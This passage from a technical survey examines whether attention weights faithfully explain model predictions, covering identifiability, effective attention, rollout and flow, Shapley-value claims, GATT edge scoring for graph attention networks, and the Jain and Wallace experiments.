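The sink still affects the output because it limits how much the other tokens contribute. Removing it and letting the softmax rescale the other two weights makes them grow tenfold and raises the class score from 0.16 to 1.6. Setting the sink's value vector to zero while keeping all the weights would change nothing. The sink's importance therefore depends on the intervention.

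The norm is also limited because it ignores direction. A long vector at right angles to w leaves the class score unchanged, and two long vectors can cancel each other. But a very short vector can't contribute much to any class score, so the norm is more useful for ruling out large contributions than for finding them.

### Different weights with the same output

Suppose three tokens have one-dimensional value vectors of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The middle token has the largest weight in the first set and the smallest in the second, but later layers receive the same number in both cases.

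Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that attention weights are not identifiable for long texts, meaning that the head's output does not determine them uniquely. With n tokens and value vectors of dimension d, the n unknown weights must satisfy d equations from the output and one more because they sum to 1. If n is larger than d + 1, these equations have infinitely many solutions. The softmax makes every original weight positive, so a small enough shift towards another solution keeps them all positive. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so their weights are not identifiable for texts of 66 tokens or more. At 512 tokens, the weights can shift in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

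Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no influence on the output. In BERT, effective attention was identical to the raw weights for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverged from them as texts grew longer. It did not show the large average weight that raw attention places on separator tokens in the middle layers, which is consistent with the finding that separators pass little information to other tokens.

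In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention: 0, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers do not sum to 1, and the last token ranks highest because its value is the largest. In general, one can calculate effective attention from the output and the value vectors alone, so it is unique but does not describe how the model distributed its attention.

Naim and Asher, in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, add the condition that the weights sum to 1 and call the result efficient attention. Both sets of weights in the example then become 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3. Their proof that efficient attention is never negative is wrong. For the same three tokens, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

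They report that replacing one set of efficient weights with another changes the model's predictions, and conclude that attention can support faithful explanations. However, two sets of efficient weights for the same value vectors differ only if the head's outputs differ. The experiment therefore shows that the head's output affects the prediction, which few people doubted. They make a better point about text classification, where there may be a harmless reason why several weightings are sufficient for the same answer. A film review can contain several passages that each show the reviewer liked the film, and a large weight on any of them would be enough.

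A further objection is that a transformer can't produce every set of weights that solves the equations, because it computes the weights from queries and keys, and the size of the keys restricts the possible patterns across a whole text. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) show that Brunner and colleagues left this restriction out of their count, so weights are more identifiable than the count suggests. Bhardwaj and colleagues still do not consider the weights unique in general. They recommend smaller keys or larger value vectors, and report that more identifiable models performed as well as standard ones on ten text classification datasets.

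Attention weights can still be relevant to selecting edges when they are non-identifiable. Nobody can work them out from the output, but the model computes one particular set, and that set affects how the output changes when an edge is removed. In the example, removing the last token lowers the output from 1 to 0.89 under the first set of weights and to 0.18 under the second. Non-identifiability is also less of a problem in sparse graphs. A paper in Cora has about four neighbours on average, and with so few senders the weights are usually unique given the full output vector. If only a single class score counts, however, three senders are enough for different weights to give the same result.

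### Gradients and LIME

Post-hoc explainers can be analysed in the same way. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived formulas for two kinds of explainer applied to a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear final layer. The first kind uses the gradient, which measures how the class score responds to small changes in a token's input vector. For one head, their result is

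gradient for token t = α_t [W_vᵀ w + (u_t − ū) W_kᵀ q / √d]

Here W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce value vectors and keys, and q is the query of the token from which the model makes its prediction. The first term comes from the change in the value vector. The second comes from the change in the attention score and contains the derivative α_t(u_t − ū) from above.

The gradient is proportional to α_t, which helps explain why gradients and attention weights often correlate. If every token's u value is close to the average, the second term vanishes and the first is α_t times a vector that is the same for all tokens. The length of the gradient then ranks tokens exactly as attention does. With several heads, the gradients add up and can partly cancel, so the two rankings may not match.

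The other explainer is LIME. It makes many copies of a text, replaces random words in each with a placeholder for unknown words, and fits a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the words that remain. Each word's coefficient is its importance. For long texts in which no word occurs twice, Lopardo and colleagues find that a word's coefficient is approximately

1.5 × (α_t u_t − α′_t u′_t)

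where α′_t and u′_t are the weight and projected value of the placeholder in the same position, with the weight calculated for a text made up entirely of placeholders. LIME therefore measures roughly a word's contribution minus the placeholder's. In tests on film reviews, the formula matched LIME's actual output well even when words were repeated.

Both explainers account for the value vectors and the final layer, and can give negative scores. Attention weights are always positive, so they can't show whether a word counts for or against a class. In one example from the paper, every method gave the word "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and one gradient method marked it as negative. Attention was the only method that ranked "popular" first.

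Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods are more informative than attention weights. For this model, the formulas support this conclusion, since a word with u_t = 0 contributes nothing regardless of its attention weight. But LIME isn't a neutral standard, because its scores depend on the placeholder. Evidence for deeper models is limited. In a six-layer classifier, Lopardo and colleagues compared LIME with the average first-layer attention on one negative review and found a correlation of −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's coefficients.

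### One ranking for every receiver

On graphs, the formula for the attention score limits which weights a model can produce. Brody and colleagues prove that a GAT layer can only compute static attention, in which each head ranks senders in the same order for every receiver. They also prove that a GATv2 layer can compute dynamic attention, in which the model can be trained to give each receiver a different top sender.

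For example, suppose each node has a single feature, +1 or −1 according to its class, and an edge is useful if it joins two nodes of the same class. Each receiver's attention should then rank senders of its own class first. The GAT score is an increasing function of a₁x_i + a₂x_j, where x_i is the receiver's feature and x_j is the sender's. This ranking requires a positive a₂ for positive receivers and a negative a₂ for negative receivers, so no single head can produce it for both.

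GATv2 applies LeakyReLU before the last learned vector instead of after it. This allows it to add up several bent functions of the two features, for example

e_ij = LeakyReLU(x_i + x_j) + LeakyReLU(−x_i − x_j) − LeakyReLU(x_i − x_j) − LeakyReLU(x_j − x_i)

When LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.2, this gives 1.6 for two nodes of the same class and −1.6 for two nodes of different classes.

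Additional heads help GAT somewhat, since each can have its own ranking. In the lookup task described earlier, eight heads were enough to fit the training data, but the model still did poorly on new graphs. Brody and colleagues also added random false edges to two standard datasets. Accuracy fell for both models, but less for GATv2, which suggests that it was better at giving false edges low weights.

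GAT's restriction does no harm if the same nodes are important to all their neighbours. According to Brody and colleagues, Veličković has said that GAT was designed for the datasets of 2017, such as Cora, where this may be the case. On some link-prediction tasks, a network without attention did better than both GAT and GATv2.

### When attention can separate useful edges from noise

Even a flexible score can only use the information in the node features. Fountoulakis, Levi and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Graph Attention Retrospective* when that information is enough to recognise useful edges. They use a random graph of n nodes in two classes, where two nodes are connected with probability p if they are in the same class and q if they are not. The feature vectors are normally distributed around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. If p is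 larger than q, the useful edges are those within a class.

In the "easy" regime, where the length of μ is much larger than σ√(log n), a two-layer score like the one above can perfectly separate edges within a class from edges between classes, with a probability that approaches 1 as the graph grows. Each edge within a class gets a weight of about 2/(np), and the others get almost nothing. With 1,000 nodes and p = 0.5, a node has about 250 neighbours in its own class, and each gets a weight of about 0.004. The original GAT score can't separate the edges this way even in the easy regime, for the reason given above.

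A simpler rule in *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) shows why the classes have to be so far apart. Each node has one number as its feature, and an edge gets a high score if its two nodes' numbers have the same sign and a low score otherwise. When the class means are one standard deviation from zero, two nodes of the same class have matching signs only 73% of the time. At three standard deviations the figure is 99.7%, but a node with 100 neighbours in its class can still easily have one with the wrong sign. As the number of edges grows, the classes must be farther apart for every edge to be scored correctly.

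Fountoulakis and colleagues show, however, that in the easy regime a linear classifier also classifies every node correctly using only the node's own features, without the graph. So attention can reliably find the useful edges only where classification doesn't require them.

In the "hard" regime, the distance between the classes is comparable to the noise. Suppose μ has length κσ and edges within a class are at least as common as edges between classes. Then even the most accurate rule based on the features of the two nodes misjudges at least a fraction 2(1 − Φ(κ))² of the edges between classes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction is about 5% for κ = 1 and 19% for κ = 0.5. The result for GAT is worse, since with bounded parameters, at least 90% of the weights in each class lie within constant factors of an equal share for almost all nodes.

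Edge weights that are equal within constant factors can still differ by, say, a factor of two. After min-max rescaling, a threshold would select some edges as important, even though the weights differ mostly because of noise in the features.

Recognising the useful edges doesn't guarantee correct predictions either. Fountoulakis and colleagues prove that even an ideal attention mechanism, which correctly distinguishes edges within a class from edges between classes, misclassifies some nodes if the features are noisy enough. Attention can also predict well without using the graph. With suitable parameters, it can put enough weight on a node's connection to itself and on neighbours with similar features to match the best linear classifier. Good accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the weights identify the edges that matter.

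The positive results use parameters that the researchers chose by hand, so they show what attention can do, not what training will find. The limits in the hard regime also apply to trained models, because the error rate for edges holds for any attention mechanism and the near-equal weights hold for any GAT with bounded parameters. A follow-up, *On Classification Thresholds for Graph Attention with Edge Features* (Fountoulakis, He and colleagues, 2022), lets the score depend on separate information about each edge. If this information is clean, attention can again pick out the useful edges, and it now has an advantage over a plain average. Averaging moves the two classes closer together by a factor of (p + q)/|p − q|, which is about 10 for p = 0.4 and q = 0.33, and attention avoids this loss. If the edge information is noisy, most weights are again within constant factors of an equal share,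 and attention has no advantage for classifying every node correctly.

They also trained models on five real datasets, using half of the features for the nodes and the other half for the edges. For each dataset they reported two tasks, each distinguishing one class from the others. They compared attention with equal weights by measuring the share of the total weight that fell on edges between nodes with the same label. For the first class in Cora, this share was 94.7% with attention and 94.2% with equal weights. Across the ten tasks, the two shares never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, and neither method was consistently more accurate.

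Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias had earlier found the same tendency in individual neighbourhoods. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reports that the weights GAT learned on Cora and Citeseer, another citation dataset, were almost always close to uniform, especially at nodes with few neighbours. They measured this by adding up the absolute differences between a node's weights and equal shares, then dividing by the number of neighbours. This measure is flawed because the sum can never exceed 2, so a node with 50 neighbours scores below 0.04 even if one of them gets all the attention. The weights they plot for individual nodes are better evidence, and these plots agree with what Zhang and colleagues found on Cora.

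A model with near-uniform attention weights can still work well, since a plain average is already effective on a graph where most neighbours share a label. But the ranking of edges by their effect on the prediction then depends almost entirely on the value vectors. If all the weights in a neighbourhood of n neighbours are equal, removing edge j changes the class score by (ū − u_j)/(n − 1), and the attention weights contain no information about which edge has the largest effect.

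## Combining attention across heads and layers

The formulas for a single layer treat each value vector as the content of one input. Deeper models mix the inputs from layer to layer, so tracing a prediction back to the inputs requires combining the attention weights of several layers.

### How quickly inputs mix

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at each position in BERT. After the first layer, the median contribution of a token to its own position was only 30.6%. The token was still the largest contributor to its position in the first three layers, and it could often still be identified from the vector. But a later layer may put a large weight on a position because of what other tokens have added to it.

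Recurrent networks mix information between words before attention computes any weights. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured how similar the resulting word vectors are in LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, using conicity, the average cosine similarity between the vectors and their mean. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, far higher than for vectors with random directions. When the vectors point in similar directions, even randomly shuffled attention weights produce a similar summary vector. This may be one reason attention is a poor guide to predictions in these models.

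### Rollout and flow

Consider a target node t in a two-layer model. In the second layer, t gives node a a weight of 0.6 and node b a weight of 0.4. In the first layer, a and b each give 0.9 to input c and 0.1 to input d. The paths from c to t then have a total weight of

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90

and those from d have 0.10. Someone who looked only at the last layer would select a and b and never see c.

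Adding up paths in this way is matrix multiplication. If A(l) is the matrix of layer l's weights, with α_ij in row i and column j, the total weights are the entries of A(2)A(1). Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, extended this to transformers, where a skip connection adds each position's old vector to the output of attention. They average the heads, mix each layer's matrix equally with the identity matrix I, and multiply the results. This is attention rollout:

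R = Â(L) Â(L−1) ⋯ Â(1), where Â(l) = ½A(l) + ½I

Their other method, attention flow, treats each weight in Â(l) as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest flow that can pass between the target and each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and paths that share a pipe share its capacity.

The table shows the results of both methods for the example. The calculation uses the same weights for t in the first and second layers, which affects the results only when the skip connection is included.

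| Input | Last layer only | Product without skip connection | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| b | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| c | 0 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| d | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

Including the skip connection moves c from first place to third. The equal split is an assumption that is accurate only if the old vector and the attention output are about equally large. Rollout scores sum to 1, but flow scores don't, because the algorithm computes each input's maximum flow separately.

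### How well the combined scores work

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that reads the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The last layer's raw weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

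This is a clear improvement over the last layer, but the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 without any combining. Correlations with gradients were 0.53 for the first layer, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the correlations with gradients were very low for raw last-layer weights (0.09), rollout (0.13) and flow (0.14). Abnar and Zuidema urged caution because rollout and flow both make many simplifying assumptions.

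Later comparisons have mostly favored other methods over rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends rollout as closer to the model's own computation than gradient-based explanations, but notes that it does not distinguish between classes. A picture of a cat and a dog gets the same rollout scores whichever animal the explanation is about. In *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026), rollout scored 0.27 in a removal test on ImageNet classifiers, while three other methods scored 0.34 to 0.38. On two-class versions of two other image datasets, rollout scored 0.15 and 0.18, while the others scored 0.40 to 0.46.

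In models that generate text, early tokens can send information to every later token, so they collect more paths. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both rollout and flow would be biased towards these tokens without a correction. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found that in six language models, three of them BERT-type, rollout concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and looked much the same for different sentences. Flow is also too slow for large models, because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. Doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16. *AtMan* (2023) ruled out flow for large language models for this reason.

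Rollout scores also become more similar across receivers as layers are added, and this has little to do with the model. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They measured how much the rollout scores differ between receivers, where 0 means the scores are identical. This difference fell from 0.17 with three layers to 0.0000015 with 20, although the models predicted age about equally well at every depth.

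The rollout formula alone nearly explains this. If all the receivers in a layer had identical attention weights, only the identity matrix, which has a weight of one half, would make their scores differ. The differences would then halve with every layer, to 0.125 after three layers and about 0.000001 after 20. In a deep model, rollout therefore ranks the inputs in practically the same order for every receiver.

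That common ranking still contains some information. It was much less uniform in the trained models than in untrained ones, and on average its top six measurements overlapped by 50% to 78% with those of a gradient-based explainer. But the rank correlation over all 72 measurements was close to zero. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to study how attention spreads through a model, and say they do not treat it as a faithful explanation.

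GAE, a widely used successor to rollout, adds gradients. According to *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), it multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, discards negative products, averages over heads to get a matrix Ā, and updates the scores R layer by layer with R ← R + ĀR. In the single-layer linear model, the gradient with respect to α_j is u_j, so the product is the contribution α_j u_j. Unlike rollout, GAE therefore accounts for the value vectors and the class, but it loses the evidence against a class by discarding negative products.

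### What averaging over heads hides

Rollout, flow and GAE all average over heads, which obscures what each head does if the heads do different jobs. *From Transformer to Biology* (2024) examined a two-layer transformer that processes states of the video game Pac-Man. One first-layer head put most of its weight on Pac-Man, while the other gave more weight to the objects worth the most points. Averaging them would make it look as if a single mechanism gave moderate weight to both. Theoretical work in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) also found that with more heads, some diverge further from the average direction.

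Averaging before multiplying can also create paths that the model doesn't use. Suppose that in the first layer, one head passes information from c to a, and another passes information from d to a. If the second layer's value matrix keeps only the first head's output, nothing from d reaches the target, but the averaged matrices still give c and d equal scores.

*GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to give more weight to informative heads. *EEGChaT* (2025), a model that selects channels from electrodes in the brain, computes a separate rollout for each head, multiplying the attention weights of head 1 across all layers, then those of head 2, and so on. This assumes that heads with the same number in successive layers correspond, but the architecture creates no special link between them, since every head can use the output of all heads in the layer below. Renumbering the heads in a layer, along with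 their learned matrices, would change the separate rollouts without changing any prediction.

### Attention flow and Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who earned it together. A player's value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins, taken over every possible order of joining. Players with identical effects get equal values, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. For a classifier, the players could be tokens and the payoff could be the probability of the predicted class, but an exact calculation for n tokens requires the payoff for all 2ⁿ subsets.

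In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) offer a proof that attention flow can be a Shapley value while raw attention and rollout cannot. For raw attention, they take the total attention as the payoff. When a token drops out, the softmax redistributes the attention it received among the remaining tokens, so the payoff falls only by the token's own outgoing weights, which sum to 1. Every token that distributes attention would then have a Shapley value of 1, however much it receives, so the attention received cannot be the Shapley value if tokens receive different amounts. They extend the argument to rollout.

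In the Shapley value analysis of attention flow, the players are tokens in the same layer and the payoff is the total flow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that blocking one token removes exactly the flow through it and leaves the flow through the others unchanged. If so, a token would add the same amount to the total regardless of the order in which tokens are added, and that amount would be its Shapley value.

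*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the claim that attention flows are Shapley values. Two tokens in the same layer can each send 0.5 to a node that can pass on only 0.5. Whichever token joins the group first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25. A maximum-flow algorithm, however, may send all 0.5 through one of them. Metzger and colleagues repair the result by calculating a separate maximum flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. They acknowledge that this makes the flows Shapley values "quite trivially".

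Any list of scores, including raw attention weights and random numbers, can be made into Shapley values the same way. If a group's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' scores, each member's Shapley value is its own score. The impossibility proof for raw attention therefore depends on the payoff that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky chose.

Even a correct proof would have shown little about faithfulness, because the payoff is an amount of attention rather than the model's output. A token with no flow adds nothing to the total flow, but this does not show how removing the token would affect the prediction. Shapley values are informative about a prediction when the payoff is computed from that prediction.

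### GATT: scoring edges for one target node

Rollout and flow score inputs, but selecting edges in a graph requires a score for each edge. Researchers who used GATs as a baseline for graph explainers usually averaged an edge's weights over layers and heads. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this averaging made attention look worse than it is. Their alternative, GATT, follows the model's calculation for one target node.

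That calculation forms a computation tree. The target node is the root, and its children are all the nodes that send it information in the last layer, including itself. Each child's own children are the nodes that send it information in the layer before, and so on, with one level below the root for each layer of the model. The same edge can occur several times. In one of their examples, a two-layer GAT classifies node 27, which receives information from node 40. The edge from 40 to 27 occurs once in the second layer, and again in the first layer because node 27 passes on to itself what it received from node 40.

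Shin and colleagues derive two principles from the tree. The proximity effect is that edges near the target tend to matter more, since they occur more often. Contribution adjustment means that each occurrence should count less if the later weights on its path to the root are small. The edge from 40 to 27 has a weight of 0.25 in the second layer and 0.9 in the first, and node 27's connection to itself has a second-layer weight of 0.25. Its GATT score is therefore

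0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475

In general, the score of the edge from j to i for target v in a model with L layers is

φ_v(j→i) = Σ_m [A(L) A(L−1) ⋯ A(m+1)]_vi · α_ij^(m)

where m runs from 1 to L and the matrix product is the identity for m = L. The bracket adds up all paths from i to the target through the later layers, as rollout does. It needs no extra identity term, because a GAT neighbourhood already includes the node itself.

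A plain average would assign the edge the same score, (0.25 + 0.9)/2 = 0.575, for every target node in the graph. It would also count weights that can't affect the target. In a two-layer model, for instance, what node 40 receives in the second layer never reaches node 27.

To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues set an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell, using 100 target nodes in each of seven datasets. For GATs with two or three layers, the drop in probability had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.88 with GATT scores, 0.05 to 0.37 with plain averages of attention weights, and about zero with random scores.

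GATT's advantage over averaging is large, but much of it seems to come from the shape of the tree. For a three-layer GAT on Cora, GATT's correlation was 0.86. Adding up an edge's weights over all its occurrences, without the adjustment, gave 0.64, and the plain average gave 0.10. The GATT formula tends to give nearby edges higher scores whatever the weights are. The terms for each layer sum to 1, so in a two-layer model the edges directly into the target get at least half of the total. A harder baseline would be the same formula with equal weights within each neighbourhood. On Cora, where the learned weights are nearly uniform, this baseline would probably do almost as well as GATT.

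The test also has a weakness, because an attention score of zero is not neutral. Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores, so setting an edge's negative score to zero raises the edge's weight.

The correlations are much weaker for GATv2, at 0.03 to 0.27. They are also low on Cora for both versions of SuperGAT, another attention-based network (0.12 to 0.17). Shin and colleagues think GAT does better because each of its heads ranks senders in the same order for every receiver. If so, GATv2 has less informative weights than GAT despite being more expressive. GATT was still good at identifying edges that changed GATv2's predicted class when altered. Its AUROC on Cora was at least 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.62 for plain averages with two layers and 0.89 with three.

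A method can also have a high correlation but rank edges poorly overall. On Arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers, GATT's ordinary correlation for a two-layer GAT was 0.78, but its rank correlation was 0.26. The scores seem to pick out a few edges with large effects without ordering the rest well. This may be enough to list the most important edges, but not to set a threshold meant to keep every edge that matters.

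With eight heads instead of one, the correlation for three-layer GATs fell from 0.85 to 0.60 on Pubmed, another citation dataset, and from 0.86 to 0.70 on Cora. Averaging over dissimilar heads doesn't seem to be the cause, because the correlation on Pubmed had already fallen to 0.71 with four heads, when it hardly mattered which single head Shin and colleagues used in each layer.

They also used two artificial datasets with known answers. In one, the model recognises the parts of small house-shaped groups of nodes, and the correct edges are those in the houses. In the other, it finds the distance to the nearest infected node, and the correct edges form the path from that node. The table shows the AUROC for three-layer models. Saliency and Integrated Gradients are gradient methods, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer learn masks over the edges, and FastDnX explains a simpler copy of the model.

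| Method | GAT, houses | GAT, infection | GATv2, houses | GATv2, infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Plain average | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Saliency | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| PGExplainer | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| FastDnX | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

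GATT is the only method above 0.85 in all four columns. It needs no training and gives the same result every time. For 10,000 target nodes in Arxiv, it took about 15 minutes, compared with almost 15 hours for PGExplainer and 4 minutes for saliency. These results make a plain average hard to justify for a GAT with more than one layer.

### Attention Graphs

El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine a model's attention weights into a single graph for all nodes. They average the heads in each layer and multiply the layers' matrices, as in rollout, but they don't add the identity matrix, so an Attention Graph leaves out whatever a node keeps through the skip connection. They justify the averaging by observing that different heads' weights were always positively correlated, although only weakly in models where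 every node attends to every other.

They trained models with one or two layers and one or two heads on seven datasets: the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, the Wikipedia networks Chameleon and Squirrel, and web pages from Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin universities. One type of model restricts attention to the edges of the input graph. Another, which they call dense, allows attention between all pairs of nodes and gets no information about the edges. A biased version also allows attention between all pairs but adds to the scores of nodes that are close together in the graph.

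El and colleagues tested whether the models without this restriction had recovered the input graph. They kept the Attention Graph entries above a threshold, chosen to give about as many edges as the input graph has, and calculated the F1 score, which is 100% for a perfect match. The biased models scored between 28% and 86%, which is not surprising, since the bonus gives them information about which nodes are close. The dense models scored below 4% on every dataset.

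A random selection of the right number of edges would match about 0.14% of Cora's edges and 0.8% of Squirrel's. The dense models scored 0.13% to 0.38% on Cora, which is close to chance, and 0.07% to 0.51% on Squirrel, which is below chance. The threshold may have made the comparison less exact, because El and colleagues searched for it in steps of 0.001, and with Cora's 2,708 nodes the average weight is only about 0.0004.

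On Cora, the dense models' attention weights did not recover the citation links, and the models classified only 69% of papers correctly, compared with 85% to 87% for models restricted to those links. This is evidence against the idea that a transformer's attention weights converge on the graph a good designer would have chosen. On the university web pages, where most links join pages of different classes, the dense models were about as accurate as the others or better. A model can therefore work well even when its Attention Graph differs from the input graph.

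In the dense models, a few nodes received large weights from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the model classifies nodes by comparing them with these "reference nodes". They did not test this by changing the nodes or the attention to them, and the nodes could equally be attention sinks. The pattern was stronger in two-layer models, but part of that increase may come from multiplying the attention matrices, which tends to make all receivers' scores more alike.

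## Experiments that replace the attention weights

Attention weights can explain a prediction only if they affect it. Researchers can test this by replacing the attention weights in a trained model and measuring how its output changes. The 2019 dispute over whether attention explains predictions began with such experiments and with comparisons between attention and other measures of importance.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this on seven two-class datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), full reviews (IMDb), tweets about drug side effects, posts about hockey or baseball (20 Newsgroups), news articles (AG News), and two sets of hospital discharge summaries, one for recognising diabetes and one for telling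 acute from chronic anaemia. They also tested it on question answering, using CNN news stories and the short artificial stories of bAbI, and on SNLI, a dataset in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, with one attention layer on top. For comparison, they trained a feedforward model that processes each word separately before attention combines the results.

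### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

The first comparison used two other scores for each word. The gradient score measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting the word.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in a text that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the average τ between attention and the other scores, given as a range when it differs between a dataset's classes.

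| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, feedforward | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDb | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

For the LSTM, attention's agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores was modest at best, and on 20 Newsgroups it was close to chance. Except on SNLI, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Agreement with attention was much higher for the feedforward model.

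Part of the feedforward model's advantage arises because a word's gradient in that model is proportional to its attention weight, as in the single-layer formulas. In the LSTM, a word also affects the output through the vectors at other positions. Its gradient includes this effect, but its attention weight does not. Jain and Wallace suspected that this mixing caused the low correlations.

Kendall's τ is also a poor measure when only the top of the ranking matters. The average IMDb review in these experiments has 179 tokens. Suppose ten of them are important, and attention ranks those ten first and in the correct order but orders the other 169 at random. The expected τ is only 0.11, because almost 90% of the pairs consist of two unimportant tokens.

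Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words could lower τ, but argued that this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. However, those two scores both estimate a word's total effect, so they can agree about small effects as well as large ones. Jain and Wallace also conceded that attention might agree with the other scores only on the top few words. In that case, a high threshold could still select the right words despite a low τ.

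### Are these scores a fair standard?

Leave-one-out scores have a clear meaning, but they understate the importance of redundant evidence. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", and either is enough for a confident positive prediction, deleting one of them barely changes the prediction, so both words get low scores. An attention layer that puts large weights on both would not match the leave-one-out ranking, but it would not obviously be wrong. Gradients measure the effect of very small changes to the input, which may not predict the effect of removing a word. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as ground truth, but they thought that consistent disagreement with both should worry people who use attention.

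Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested how much post-hoc explainers agree with each other. They ran LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods that approximate Shapley values on an LSTM and DistilBERT, using five datasets. For DistilBERT, they used attention rollout as the attention score. The table gives the average τ, excluding comparisons between a method and its own Shapley variant.

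| Model | Among post-hoc explainers | Between attention and explainers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The LSTM result partly supports the original argument. On IMDb, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed with each other at a τ of 0.65 even though they work very differently, while attention reached only about 0.2 with either. For DistilBERT, there was no consensus among the explainers. Rollout agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with one another, so a low correlation there isn't evidence against attention in particular.

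Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging explanations by rank correlation unless they know the correct ranking. The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) gives the same reason, that agreement between methods is a sensible goal only if one of them is nearly ideal. A longer version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), recommends having people check whether explanations match their intuition for the task. This tests plausibility, though, and can't replace a test of faithfulness.

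More recent results make gradients look even less suitable as a standard. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient explanations of seven language models by changing the models' inputs. In the deletion tests, 18 of 56 English configurations had a win rate below 50%, which the paper classes as "anti-faithful". Most of these used gradients, which ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest and missed the words relevant to the task. Attention was also inconsistent. In one set of results for GPT-2, its win rate was 44.0% on IMDb and 70.8% on AG News.

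### Shuffled and adversarial weights

The second expectation was that different weights should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace kept each text's word vectors, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. They measured change as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. With two classes, this is the size of the change in either class's probability.

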